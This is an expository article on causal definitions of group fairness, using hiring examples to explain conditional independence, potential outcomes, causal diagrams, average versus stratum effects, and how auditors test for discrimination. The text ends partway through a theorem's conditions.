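# Causal Group Fairness as Conditional Independence Given Covariates

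## Group differences, covariates and causal effects

Group fairness concerns how decisions such as hiring or bail differ across groups of people. One definition uses a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions are not supposed to depend. It requires that decisions not vary with this attribute among people who share certain other recorded characteristics, called *covariates*. Interpreted statistically, this means that among people with the same covariates, each group should get the same decisions equally often. The requirement can also be interpreted causally, to mean that the attribute should not affect the decision, so a woman should get the decision she would have got as a man. Decisions can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other, and most of the subject concerns when this happens.

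### An employer with two posts

Suppose an employer hires 60% of applicants for easy posts and 20% of applicants for hard posts, regardless of sex. Five hundred women and five hundred men apply, but women and men apply for the two kinds of post in different proportions.

| Post | Women applying | Women hired | Men applying | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
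| Hard | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Both | 500 | 140 (28%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

Overall, the employer hires 28% of the women and 52% of the men, a gap of −24 percentage points (women minus men), even though women and men are hired at the same rate within each post. Each overall rate is an average of the two posts' hiring rates, weighted by the share of the group's applications that went to each post. For women this is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%, and for men 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. There would be no gap if the posts had the same hiring rate or if women and men applied to them in the same proportions. For example, if half of each sex had applied for each post, both overall rates would have been 40%.

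This well-known pattern belongs to the family of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables appears, vanishes or reverses within subgroups of a population. Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions are a famous real case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses the name "Yule's association paradox" for the variety seen here, in which two variables are associated in the whole population but not in any subgroup. In its example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but the association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

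### Two kinds of parity

Let A stand for the attribute, with A=1 for women and A=0 for men. Let Y be the decision, with Y=1 if the employer hires the applicant, and let X be the covariates, which here means only the post. *Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the same hiring rate in both groups:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = P(Y=1 | A=0).

The shorthand is Y ⊥ A, read "Y is independent of A". The employer fails this test by 24 points. *Conditional statistical parity* requires equal rates only among applicants who share the same covariate values, a set of cases known as a *stratum*:

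P(Y=1 | A=1, X=x) = P(Y=1 | A=0, X=x) for every value x.

This is *conditional independence*, written Y ⊥ A | X, and the employer passes. (For a yes-or-no decision, equal rates are all that independence asks. If Y were a salary offer, the whole distribution of offers would have to match within each stratum.)

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, defined the conditional version for bail as equal detention rates across racial groups among defendants who match on a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors, such as the number of prior convictions. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) calls this idea conditional demographic parity and traces it to earlier work that Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders published in 2011 and 2013.

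Groups can have equal overall rates without having equal rates among people with the same covariates, and vice versa. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that an auditor who looks only at overall rates can raise a false alarm over a gap explained by a task-relevant feature such as education. The auditor can also miss a system that looks fair on average but ranks women below men with identical qualifications. Testing conditional independence is meant to avoid both errors.

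An employer can fail conditional parity even if it never records sex. If, within each post, it prefers applicants who have done military service, in a country where mostly men serve, it will hire men at a higher rate in each stratum. Whether an employer passes also depends on the list of covariates. The employer in the table passes given the post, but it might not given both the post and the applicant's degree, which the table does not record.

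### Potential outcomes

To make the causal claim that sex affected a hiring decision is to compare the decision a woman received with the one she would have received as a man. Each applicant has two *potential outcomes*, usually written Y(1) for the decision they would get as a woman and Y(0) for the decision they would get as a man. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin formalised it and extended it to observational studies in 1974.

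The effect of sex on one applicant is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). It equals −1 for someone whom the employer would hire only as a man, +1 for someone whom it would hire only as a woman, and 0 for everyone else. No one can observe both values for the same applicant. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) explain this for hiring in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*: when an employer turns a woman down, her Y(1) is known to be 0, but her Y(0) can never be known. The employer's table therefore gives Y(1) for each of the 400 women who applied for the hard post (80 ones and 320 zeros), but Y(0) for none of them. Wang and colleagues describe causal inference as a missing-data problem, in which at least one of the two values is missing for every case.

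Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his illustrations, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme before sitting a test cannot also have spent that year on the standard programme. Even with a light switch, which anyone can flick both ways, inferring the effect on the lamp relies on the room behaving the same from one minute to the next. That assumption is less plausible if the lights have been flickering all evening.

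His statistical way around the problem is to study average effects instead of individual ones. The *average treatment effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population. The *stratum effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x], is the same mean within one stratum, and the technical literature calls it the conditional average treatment effect. An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The information about the two terms can therefore come from different people, with women's results used for Y(1) and men's for Y(0).

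The difference between women's and men's rates measures a causal effect only if the women's results are a fair guide to what would happen if everyone were a woman, and likewise for the men's. In a randomised experiment, random assignment ensures this on average. An employer's records don't come from random assignment, so inferring effects from them requires three assumptions: consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness.

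### Causal diagrams

Whether it helps to compare people within strata depends on how the covariate came about. A *causal diagram* shows this. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. A missing arrow matters as much as a drawn one, because it means that whoever drew the diagram assumes there is no direct effect. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, value these diagrams mainly because they force investigators to state assumptions that data alone cannot prove.

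In the employer's case, the disputed arrow runs from A to Y. The three diagrams below all omit it, so in each one the employer does not directly consider sex. The diagrams differ only in the position of X.

**Confounder (A ← X → Y).** A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them associated even if neither affects the other. The post does not affect an applicant's sex, so the example needs a change. Suppose that a researcher sends the employer 1,000 fictitious applications, 500 for each post, and puts a woman's name on 100 for the easy post and 400 for the hard one, choosing at random which applications within each post get them. A is now the sex that the employer infers from the name, and the post helps to determine it. If the employer accepts 60% of applications for the easy post and 20% for the hard one, as before, the results match the table exactly. The overall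 gap of 24 points comes entirely from how the researcher distributed the names between the posts. Comparing applications within each post removes this gap and shows that the name has zero effect.

Confounding can hide a difference as easily as it can create one. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises teachers for being given a class of low-scoring pupils. In high-income neighbourhoods, it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 6.75% of those with high-scoring ones. In low-income neighbourhoods, the figures are 1% and 2%. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of each group, so statistical parity holds. The overall rates match because low-scoring classes are rare in high-income neighbourhoods, where having one raises a teacher's risk of being fired. Weighting the two kinds of neighbourhood equally, as they occur in the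 example, gives rates of 13% for teachers with low-scoring classes and about 4.4% for the others.

**Mediator (A → X → Y).** With real applicants, it is more natural to draw the arrow from sex to post, because girls and boys get different schooling and advice and later apply for different jobs. The post is then a *mediator*, a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. In this diagram, sex changes an applicant's chance of a job through the post, and the average effect is the full −24 points if sex and hiring have no common cause. Comparing applicants within each post blocks the only path for this effect. The resulting difference of zero is the *direct effect*, the part that does not pass through the mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel example of a drug that lowers the risk of heart disease only by producing a certain chemical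 in the blood. Among patients with the same level of the chemical, those who took the drug do no better than those who did not, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug is useless.

The made-up applications and the real applicants yield identical tables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diagram with a confounder and the corresponding diagram with a mediator imply the same pattern of independence, with an association overall and none within strata, so no amount of data on these three variables can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires knowing how people came to apply for the posts.

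**Collider (A → X ← Y).** A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Holding the covariate fixed does harm here, because it can create an association between two unrelated causes. Bashir and colleagues give a dental example. Poor plaque control and a faulty immune response both contribute to gum disease, so a patient who has gum disease despite very clean teeth probably has the immune problem. The two causes are therefore associated among people with the disease, even if they are independent in the whole population.

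For a hiring version, suppose a different employer hires 200 of 500 female applicants and 200 of 500 male applicants without regard to sex. It then holds a mentoring evening and invites every woman who applied, along with everyone it hired. The invitations go to 500 women, 200 of whom were hired, and 200 men, all of whom were hired. An analyst who controls for the invitation will find a hiring rate of 40% among invited women and 100% among invited men, a gap of 60 percentage points, even though sex had no effect on hiring.

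Adding covariates is therefore not a cautious default. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) observe that people who adjust for covariates often rely on such causal reasoning without saying so, and argue that they should state it.

### What the employer's table leaves open

If a rejected woman complained, the employer with two posts would point out that it hired men and women at equal rates within each post. Do these equal rates show that sex had no effect on its hiring, and do they show that the hiring was fair?

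In the hiring example, the 400 women who applied for the hard post may have been better qualified than the 100 men, so that the employer would have hired 120 of the women, rather than 80, if it had thought they were men. Their sex would then have reduced the number of women hired by 40, yet the table would still show a hiring rate of 20% for both sexes.

Even if the employer treated every application the same, someone could ask why four in five women applied for the post that was hardest to get. Loftus and colleagues note that an outcome that appears fair after adjustment can still be judged unfair because of what shaped people's choices. The employer may have had nothing to do with those choices. But the rates within each post would also match if its recruiters had steered women towards the hardest post, or if it had opened few places there because women wanted them.

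## When conditional independence means no causal effect

The employer with two posts hired women and men at equal rates within each post. Whether this shows that sex had no effect depends partly on what "no effect" means, because the phrase covers at least four claims of different strength. Let A be the sex that the employer perceives when it opens an application. By then the applicant has already chosen a post, so A cannot affect X. (If A were a person's sex from birth, it could affect the choice of post, and X would be a mediator.)

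### Four meanings of "no effect"

From strongest to weakest, the claims are:

1. *Sharp null*: no applicant's decision would change, so Y(1) = Y(0) for everyone.
2. *Equal distributions*: in every stratum, Y(1) and Y(0) have the same distribution.
3. *Zero stratum effects*: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x] = 0 for every x.
4. *Zero average effect*: E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0.

Each claim implies the ones below it. If nobody's decision would change, Y(1) and Y(0) are the same variable, so they have the same distribution in every stratum. Equal distributions have equal means, so every stratum effect is zero. The average treatment effect is the average of the stratum effects, weighted by the share of people in each stratum, so it is zero too. Statisticians associate the sharp null with Ronald Fisher and the zero average effect with Neyman. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (Athey, Nareklishvili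 and Spiess, 2026) places the claim of equal distributions between the two.

None of these implications can be reversed in general. In *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) invent 20 Greek gods who may or may not receive heart transplants. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect on mortality is zero, but the transplant would kill six gods and save six others. Within each stratum, the death rate is also the same with or without a transplant, at one quarter for gods in non-critical condition and two thirds for those in critical condition. Equal distributions therefore do not imply the sharp null.

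Stratum effects can also be zero when the distributions differ, provided that the outcome has more than two values. Suppose an employer offers £40,000 to everyone it perceives as a woman, but offers £30,000 to half of those it perceives as men and £50,000 to the other half. The mean offer is £40,000 for both groups. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (Jain and Luedtke, 2026) gives a subtler example. Without the treatment, outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every stratum. With it, they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 in half the strata, and evenly over the rest of the original range in the other half. The mean is zero in every stratum, with or without the treatment. When the strata are pooled, the treated outcomes are again spread evenly between −1 and 1, so comparing only the overall distributions would also miss the effect.

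This cannot happen with a yes-or-no decision, because the hiring rate determines the whole distribution. If the employer hires 20%, it rejects 80%. For hiring, equal distributions and zero stratum effects are therefore equivalent. A zero average effect is a weaker condition, because the effects of favouring men for one post and women for the other can cancel out.

### Fairness on average

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned the weakest of the four claims into a definition of fairness. A decision rule is *fair on average causal effect* (FACE) if E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0 over the whole population. It is *fair on average causal effect on the treated* (FACT) if the same mean is zero within one group, which for women gives

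E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] = 0.

The word "treated" comes from medical studies and here means the group in question. For hiring, FACE compares the hiring rate if all the applicants were women with the rate if they were all men. FACT for women compares the actual hiring rate of the women who applied with the rate if those same people had been men. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) identifies the mean difference in FACE with a standard causal quantity, the expected total effect, and the mean difference in FACT with another, the effect of treatment on the treated.

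The average effect and the effect among women can differ because women and men are distributed differently across strata. Suppose that being perceived as a woman lowered any applicant's chance of a hard post by 10 percentage points and made no difference for the easy post. Half of the employer's 1,000 applicants want the hard post, so the average effect is −5 points. But 80% of the women want it, so the effect is −8 points among women and −2 among men. A complaint on behalf of the women who applied concerns the effect among women. Khademi and colleagues estimate both quantities from real data and report that they can lead to different findings about discrimination.

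*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) calls a zero average effect *causal parity* and zero stratum effects *conditional causal parity*. It describes the conditional version as the most stringent of the causal criteria it compares. But none of those criteria is the sharp null, which is closest to what a rejected applicant means when she says that the employer would have hired her if she had been a man.

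### Consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness

All four claims compare two potential outcomes, but the employer's records contain only one of them for each applicant. Three assumptions connect the claims to the records.

*Consistency* means that the recorded decision is the potential outcome for the sex that the employer actually perceived:

Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0).

For a woman, A=1, so the second term is zero and her recorded decision is Y(1). Hernán and Robins caution that this is less simple than it looks, because it assumes that Y(1) has a definite value. It might not have one if there are several ways to be perceived as a woman and the employer reacts to them differently, and it will not have one if the decision also depends on the sex of the other applicants. Rahmattalabi and Xiang imagine a recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women in a row. The recruiter might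 view a fourth woman more favorably, or might feel that it is time to hire a man.

(Many authors treat this second requirement, known as no interference, as a separate assumption. They often combine it with the requirement of a single version of the treatment under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.)

A fixed number of places also creates interference. The employer hired 100 of the 500 applicants for the hard post. If it has exactly 100 places and always fills them, it will hire 20% of the applicants whether it perceives them all as women or all as men. Comparing those two scenarios would therefore show no effect, however strongly the employer prefers men. It makes more sense to ask what would happen if only one applicant's perceived sex changed. In a large pool, that change hardly alters anyone else's chances, so treating the cases as separate is a reasonable approximation.

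*Positivity*, or overlap, means that every stratum has a non-zero probability of containing members of each group:

0 < P(A=1 | X=x) < 1 for every x that occurs in the population.

Women make up 20% of the applicants for the easy post and 80% of those for the hard one, so positivity holds. It fails in another of Rahmattalabi and Xiang's examples, where every woman in the pool has a PhD and every man has only a master's degree, so the employer's view of women can't be separated from its view of PhDs.

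*Unconfoundedness* means that, within each stratum, the attribute is independent of the potential outcomes:

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, for a=0 and a=1.

At the hard post, this means that if the employer had perceived the 100 men as women, it would have hired them at the same rate as the 400 actual women. Likewise, if it had perceived the women as men, it would have hired them at the same rate as the actual men. Hernán and Robins call this assumption exchangeability, because the two groups could trade places without changing the results, and it is also commonly called ignorability.

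Unconfoundedness differs from the fairness condition Y ⊥ A | X, although the two look similar in symbols. Unconfoundedness concerns what the employer would do with each applicant if it perceived them as having a given sex, whereas the fairness condition concerns what it did. In the researcher's fictitious applications, unconfoundedness holds because the researcher assigns the names at random within each post, so the applications with women's names are no better or worse on average than the others. If the employer then rejects some applications because they have a woman's name, its decisions depend on perceived sex and conditional independence fails.

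Athey and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that A is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) jointly, which random assignment also ensures. The argument below requires only that A is independent of each potential outcome separately. For stratum effects, it is enough that each potential outcome has the same mean in both groups.

### From potential outcomes to hiring records

The aim is to express E[Y(a) | X=x], the mean decision in a stratum if everyone in it had attribute value a, in terms of recorded decisions. This takes two steps:

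E[Y(a) | X=x] = E[Y(a) | A=a, X=x] (by unconfoundedness)

E[Y(a) | A=a, X=x] = E[Y | A=a, X=x] (by consistency)

For the hard post and a=0, the mean E[Y(0) | X=hard] is the share of all 500 applicants whom the employer would hire if it perceived them as men. Nobody can count these people, because the employer perceived 400 of the applicants as women. But the share for all 500 is a weighted average of the share among the women and the share among the men. Unconfoundedness makes those two shares equal, so an analyst can use the share among the men alone. Positivity ensures that some men applied for the hard post. Otherwise, E[Y(0) | A=0, X=hard] would be an average over nobody and therefore undefined.

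By consistency, a man's Y(0) is the decision he received, so we can replace the potential outcome in the calculation with the men's observed decisions. The employer hired 20 of the 100 men, so it would have hired 20% of all 500 applicants if they had all been men.

Subtracting the result for a=0 from the result for a=1 gives the stratum effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x] = E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, X=x].

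This derivation is standard, and *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) presents it in three lines. The employer's table gives every quantity on the right-hand side. The stratum effect is 60% − 60% = 0 for the easy post and 20% − 20% = 0 for the hard one.

The argument can fail at the step that relies on unconfoundedness. Suppose, as before, that the employer would have hired 120 of the women at the hard post if they had been men, instead of 80. Adding the 20 men it did hire gives 140 out of 500, so E[Y(0) | X=hard] is 28%, while the estimate from the records is 20%. Consistency and positivity still hold, and the table is unchanged.

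### The adjustment formula

To get from strata to the whole population, average over the covariates:

E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | A=a, X=x] × P(X=x), summing over every value x.

This is the *adjustment formula*, and epidemiologists call the method standardisation. Half of all the applicants want each post, so for the employer it gives

E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

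The average effect is zero. The raw hiring rates of 28% and 52% weight each sex's results by the posts that sex applied for, whereas the adjustment formula weights both sexes' results by the posts that all applicants applied for. FACT for women also uses the same weights for both terms, based on the posts that women applied for.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that conditional causal parity implies causal parity, whereas conditional statistical parity does not imply statistical parity, as the employer example shows. A causal comparison considers the same people twice, so both terms average over the strata with the same weights. If the terms are equal in every stratum, their averages must be equal too.

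The formula can also reveal an effect that doesn't appear in the raw rates. Makhlouf and colleagues used it to obtain the unequal firing rates in their teacher example, where the raw rates were equal.

Hernán and Robins invented their family of gods and know every potential outcome, so they can check the formula's answer against the truth, which is impossible with real data. In the observed data, 7 of the 13 gods who received a heart transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not. Transplants look harmful because gods in critical condition were more likely to receive one. Among the 12 critical cases, the death rate was two thirds in both the transplant and no-transplant groups, and among the other eight it was one quarter in both. The formula gives a risk of death of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 50% with or without a transplant, which matches the ten deaths out of 20 in the full list of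 potential outcomes.

### What is equivalent to what

The same two steps work for whole distributions as well as for means. Replacing Y(a) with an indicator of whether Y(a) is at most y gives P(Y(a) ≤ y | X=x) = P(Y ≤ y | A=a, X=x). Under consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness, it follows that

Y ⊥ A | X if and only if Y(1) and Y(0) have the same distribution in every stratum.

For a yes-or-no decision, conditional independence therefore holds if and only if every stratum effect is zero. For salaries and other outcomes with more than two values, conditional independence still implies that every stratum effect is zero, but the converse does not hold. For example, the employer with the £40,000 offers has a stratum effect of zero but violates conditional independence.

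Athey and colleagues build statistical tests on this equivalence, and they do so by turning the condition around. If Y is independent of A given X, then learning the outcome does not help anyone guess the attribute:

P(A=1 | Y, X) = P(A=1 | X).

At the employer, hiring is independent of gender given the post. Women are 20% of applicants for the easy post and 20% of those hired for it (60 of 300). For the hard post, they are 80% of applicants and 80% of hires (80 of 100). The tests use machine learning to check whether adding the outcomes to the covariates improves a prediction of the attribute. This is convenient when the outcome has many parts, such as a salary, a grade and a starting date. The tests are designed to detect an effect, not to estimate its size or direction.

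With enough data, a test for an exact match will reject it over a trivial difference. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, give the example of a language model that rates photographs of men at 73% and photographs of women at 73.5%. Their test compares the distribution of a model's outputs before and after a change to the sensitive attribute, and counts the model as fair if the distance between the two is within a tolerance, which has to be chosen on non-statistical grounds.

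Conditional independence also implies a zero average effect, since the stratum effects are all zero. The converse requires further assumptions. If we assume that no two stratum effects have opposite signs, a zero average effect implies that they are all zero. For example, if being perceived as a woman does not help in any stratum, every term in the average is zero or negative, so the terms sum to zero only if each is zero. The assumption is plausible for an employer that might be prejudiced against women and has no reason to favour them, but less so for one trying to recruit more women into certain posts. Even under this assumption, a zero average effect shows only that the stratum effects are zero, which for salaries is not enough to establish conditional independence.

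Without unconfoundedness, the equivalence fails in both directions. Rates can be equal even though sex affects decisions, as with the better-qualified women. They can also differ when sex affects nobody's decision. If the men who apply for the hard post have more experience than the women, an employer that ignores sex will hire the men at a higher rate.

### Individuals whom the rates conceal

Even when all three assumptions hold, equal rates do not establish the sharp null. Consider a stratum of four applicants, where 1 means the employer hires the person and 0 means it does not.

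| Applicant | Perceived sex | As a woman, Y(1) | As a man, Y(0) | Recorded decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Beth | Woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Carl | Man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | Man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The employer hires one of the two women and one of the two men. It would also hire half of each pair if it perceived everyone as a woman (Beth and Carl) or everyone as a man (Ann and Carl), so unconfoundedness holds and the stratum effect is zero. But Ann lost a job because the employer saw her as a woman, and Beth gained one for the same reason. (The stronger, joint version of unconfoundedness fails here, because sex matters only for the two women. It would hold in a larger stratum where all four kinds of applicant were equally common among women and men, and the rates would still be equal.)

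This could happen if two managers split the applications, one preferring men and the other women, and the records did not show which manager read each application. If the records named the manager, an analyst could stratify by manager and would find the two effects. Conditional independence given one set of covariates therefore does not guarantee independence given a more detailed set.

Neither collecting more applications of the same kind nor randomising the names would solve the problem. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that even a randomised experiment reveals only the distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) in each stratum, which do not determine the distribution of the difference between them. An experiment can show that the employer would hire 20% of applicants if all were women and 20% if all were men, but not whether the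 same people would be hired in both cases.

*What's the Harm?* (2022), however, develops bounds on the fraction of people whom a change harms. A simple version works for the employer if the three assumptions hold. At the hard post, the employer would hire 20% of applicants if they were women and 20% if they were men. These could be the same people, in which case sex harms nobody, or entirely different people, so the share whom the employer would hire only as men lies between 0 and 20%. At the easy post, each group is 60% of applicants, so the two must overlap by at least 20%, and the employer would hire at most 40% only as men. Over both posts, the employer would hire between 0 and 300 of the 1,000 applicants only as men, and an equal number only as women. Reaching 300 would take large biases in both directions that cancel exactly at each post, which is hard to believe. A handful of cases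 like Ann's and Beth's is much easier to believe, and the hiring rates would look the same.

Some decisions also involve luck. Hernán and Robins consider potential outcomes that are probabilities, such as a 90% risk of death with treatment and a 10% risk without it. If the employer draws lots among suitable applicants, there may be no fact about whether it would have hired a particular woman had she been a man. The natural version of the sharp null is then that each applicant would have had the same chance of being hired as a man or as a woman.

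### Which assumptions data can check

An auditor can check positivity by counting the women and men in each stratum. With two posts and 1,000 applicants, the auditor can quickly read these counts from the table.

By contrast, Khademi and colleagues say that observational data alone can neither verify nor contradict unconfoundedness. To check it at the hard post, the auditor would have to compare the rate at which the employer hired the women with the rate at which it would have hired the men if it had perceived them as women. The records contain no information about the second rate. Recording more covariates, such as qualifications and experience, may make the assumption more credible, but the second rate is still unknown within each new stratum. Support for the assumption has to come from outside the records, either from knowledge of how the employer makes decisions or from a design like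 the one with randomly chosen names.

Consistency depends partly on whether the treatment is well enough defined. Hernán and Robins leave that judgement to experts, and accept that later findings may prove the experts wrong. In fairness research, Khademi and colleagues regard the requirement of a single version of the treatment as trivially satisfied for a protected attribute. Rahmattalabi and Xiang disagree, because an employer that infers race from a name may act differently from one that infers it from a postcode.

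If we assume consistency but not unconfoundedness, the data only bound the average effect. The employer hired 140 women, who are 14% of all applicants. Had the 500 men been perceived as women, it might have hired none or all of them, so E[Y(1)] is between 14% and 64%. Similarly, it hired 260 men, so E[Y(0)] is between 26% and 76%. The average effect is therefore between 14 − 76 = −62 and 64 − 26 = +38 points. Calculating the bounds within each post and then averaging them gives the same range, so the equal hiring rates within posts do not narrow it. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), which credits these bounds to independent work by Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990, notes that they always include zero. Without further assumptions, the employer's records cannot establish whether being perceived as a woman helped or hurt applicants on average.

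## Stratum effects that cancel in the average

Suppose the employer with two posts starts to take sex into account. Being perceived as a woman now lowers an applicant's chance of getting the easy post by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of getting the hard one by 20. The same people apply as before, and consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness hold, so the difference in hiring rates at each post is the effect of perceived sex.

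| Post | Women applying | Women hired | Men applying | Men hired | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 240 (60%) | −20 points |
| Hard | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | +20 points |
| Both | 500 | 200 (40%) | 500 | 260 (52%) | |

Conditional independence fails at both posts. But half of all the applicants want each post, so the average effect is zero.

### How the averages weight the strata

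The averages for everyone, for women and for men each weight the two posts by where those people applied:

Everyone: 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0

Women: 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 20 = +12

Men: 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 20 = −12

The employer therefore satisfies FACE, which requires a zero average effect over the whole population, but fails FACT, which requires a zero average effect within a group. It hired 200 of the women and would have hired 140 if it had perceived them as men (60 at the easy post and 80 at the hard one). It hired 260 of the men and would have hired 200 if it had perceived them as women. Each sex as a whole gained from the employer's bias because each applied mainly for the post where the employer favoured it.

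The raw gap leads to yet another conclusion. Women's overall hiring rate is 12 points below men's, even though being perceived as women raised it by 12 points. Without that increase, it would have been 28%, 24 points below the men's rate, as in the original example.

FACT can also hold while FACE fails. If the effects were −20 points at the easy post and +5 at the hard one, the average effect among the women would be zero (0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 5 = 0), but the average effect over everyone would be −7.5 points.

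Requiring the average effect to be zero among women and also among men would be enough for this employer, because both averages are zero only if the effect is zero in each of the two posts. It would not be enough with three posts. Suppose that 20%, 40% and 40% of the women apply for the three posts, and 40%, 40% and 20% of the men. Effects of −10, +15 and −10 points then average zero among the women, among the men and overall.

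An average can also change when the employer's behaviour does not. If 70% of applicants wanted the hard post, unchanged treatment at each post would produce an average effect of +8 points. A zero average also does not compensate the 20 women who are denied a job at the easy post because of the bias, since the 80 women who gain one at the hard post are different people.

### Cancellation in real hiring

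Researchers have often sent employers fictitious applications and varied the applicant's sex at random. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed 57 of these experiments, most of which counted callbacks (replies showing interest in the applicant). Presenting the applicant as a woman raised the rate of positive responses by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the effect rose with the share of women already working in the occupation. The fitted effect runs from −3.0 points in an occupation with no women to +5.1 in one with only women, and is zero at about 37% women. The sign of the average therefore depends on which occupations the researchers chose.

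Occupations dominated by men tend to pay more, so the jobs that women lose are worth more than the ones they gain. Galos and Coppock therefore reject the conclusion that men and women face equal bias in different occupations.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, found a similar pattern across companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, which contacted men and women at about the same rate overall. But the gap between the sexes varied across firms, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points after allowing for chance. Bias against men at some firms roughly offset bias against women at others.

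The design of a decision rule can also cause cancellation. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026) show in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* that optimising a rule under an average constraint alone generally leaves unequal treatment within strata.

### Why auditors use averages

Averages are still useful because, as Yang and colleagues note, they are statistically tractable and a designer can impose a zero average effect as a single linear constraint. If an employer is biased in the same direction in every stratum, testing the average will also detect the bias with far less data than testing each stratum separately.

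Suppose an employer has 20 posts and that 25 women and 25 men apply for each. It hires 50% of the men and 40% of the women at every post. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is about 14 percentage points for the effect at one post but only 3 for the average over all 20. At the conventional 5% significance level, a test of the average has about an 89% chance of detecting the effect (its *power*), compared with about 11% for a test at a single post.

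Separate tests also create a problem of multiple comparisons. If sex had no effect at any post, 20 tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold for each post is 0.25%. This limits false alarms but makes real effects even harder to detect.

Two other tests use all the strata at once. A *heterogeneity test* checks whether the stratum effects differ from each other by more than chance would explain. In the usual version, Cochran's Q, the auditor divides each estimate's distance from the weighted mean of the estimates by its standard error, then adds up the squares of the results. A *joint test* uses distances from zero instead, to check whether every stratum effect is zero. For a yes-or-no decision, every stratum effect being zero is the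 same as conditional independence.

The table gives the approximate power of each test for the employer with 20 posts, and for another employer that hires 50% of the men at every post but 30% of the women at ten posts and 70% at the other ten.

| Test | −10 points at all 20 posts | −20 points at ten posts, +20 at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 89% | 5% |
| At least one post significant, after Bonferroni | 19% | 71% |
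| Heterogeneity | 5% | over 99% |
| Joint test | 41% | over 99% |

The 5% figures are false-alarm rates. A test of the average can't detect effects that cancel, and a heterogeneity test can't detect a bias that is the same in every stratum. The joint test works in both cases, but has less than half the power of the average test against a uniform bias. A sensible plan is to test both the average and the heterogeneity, each at the 2.5% level.

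Finding that effects differ is easier than finding out where they occur. Kline and colleagues used a correction that is less strict than Bonferroni's. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the firms it flags. With a limit of 5%, they could identify only one firm that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. Similarly, Galos and Coppock could estimate the relationship between bias and the share of women separately in 37 studies, but it was significant in only seven.

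With many covariates, an auditor may not know which strata to compare. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method that searches for the subgroups in which two populations differ most. The method is useful for choosing subgroups to examine, but the largest of many estimated differences is usually an overestimate, so the auditor should test the subgroup again on applicants who were not part of the search.

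### Covariates with continuous values

These tests all need several women and men in each stratum. If the covariate is a score with many decimal places, no two applicants will have the same value. The auditor then has to compare applicants with similar scores and assume that small differences don't matter much.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem applies to tests of Y ⊥ A | X under these conditions:

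- The data are n independent observations from the same distribution.
- The covariates X are continuous, meaning that they have a probability density. A and Y may be continuous or discrete.
- The test is valid at level α, which means that it rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution that satisfies conditional independence.

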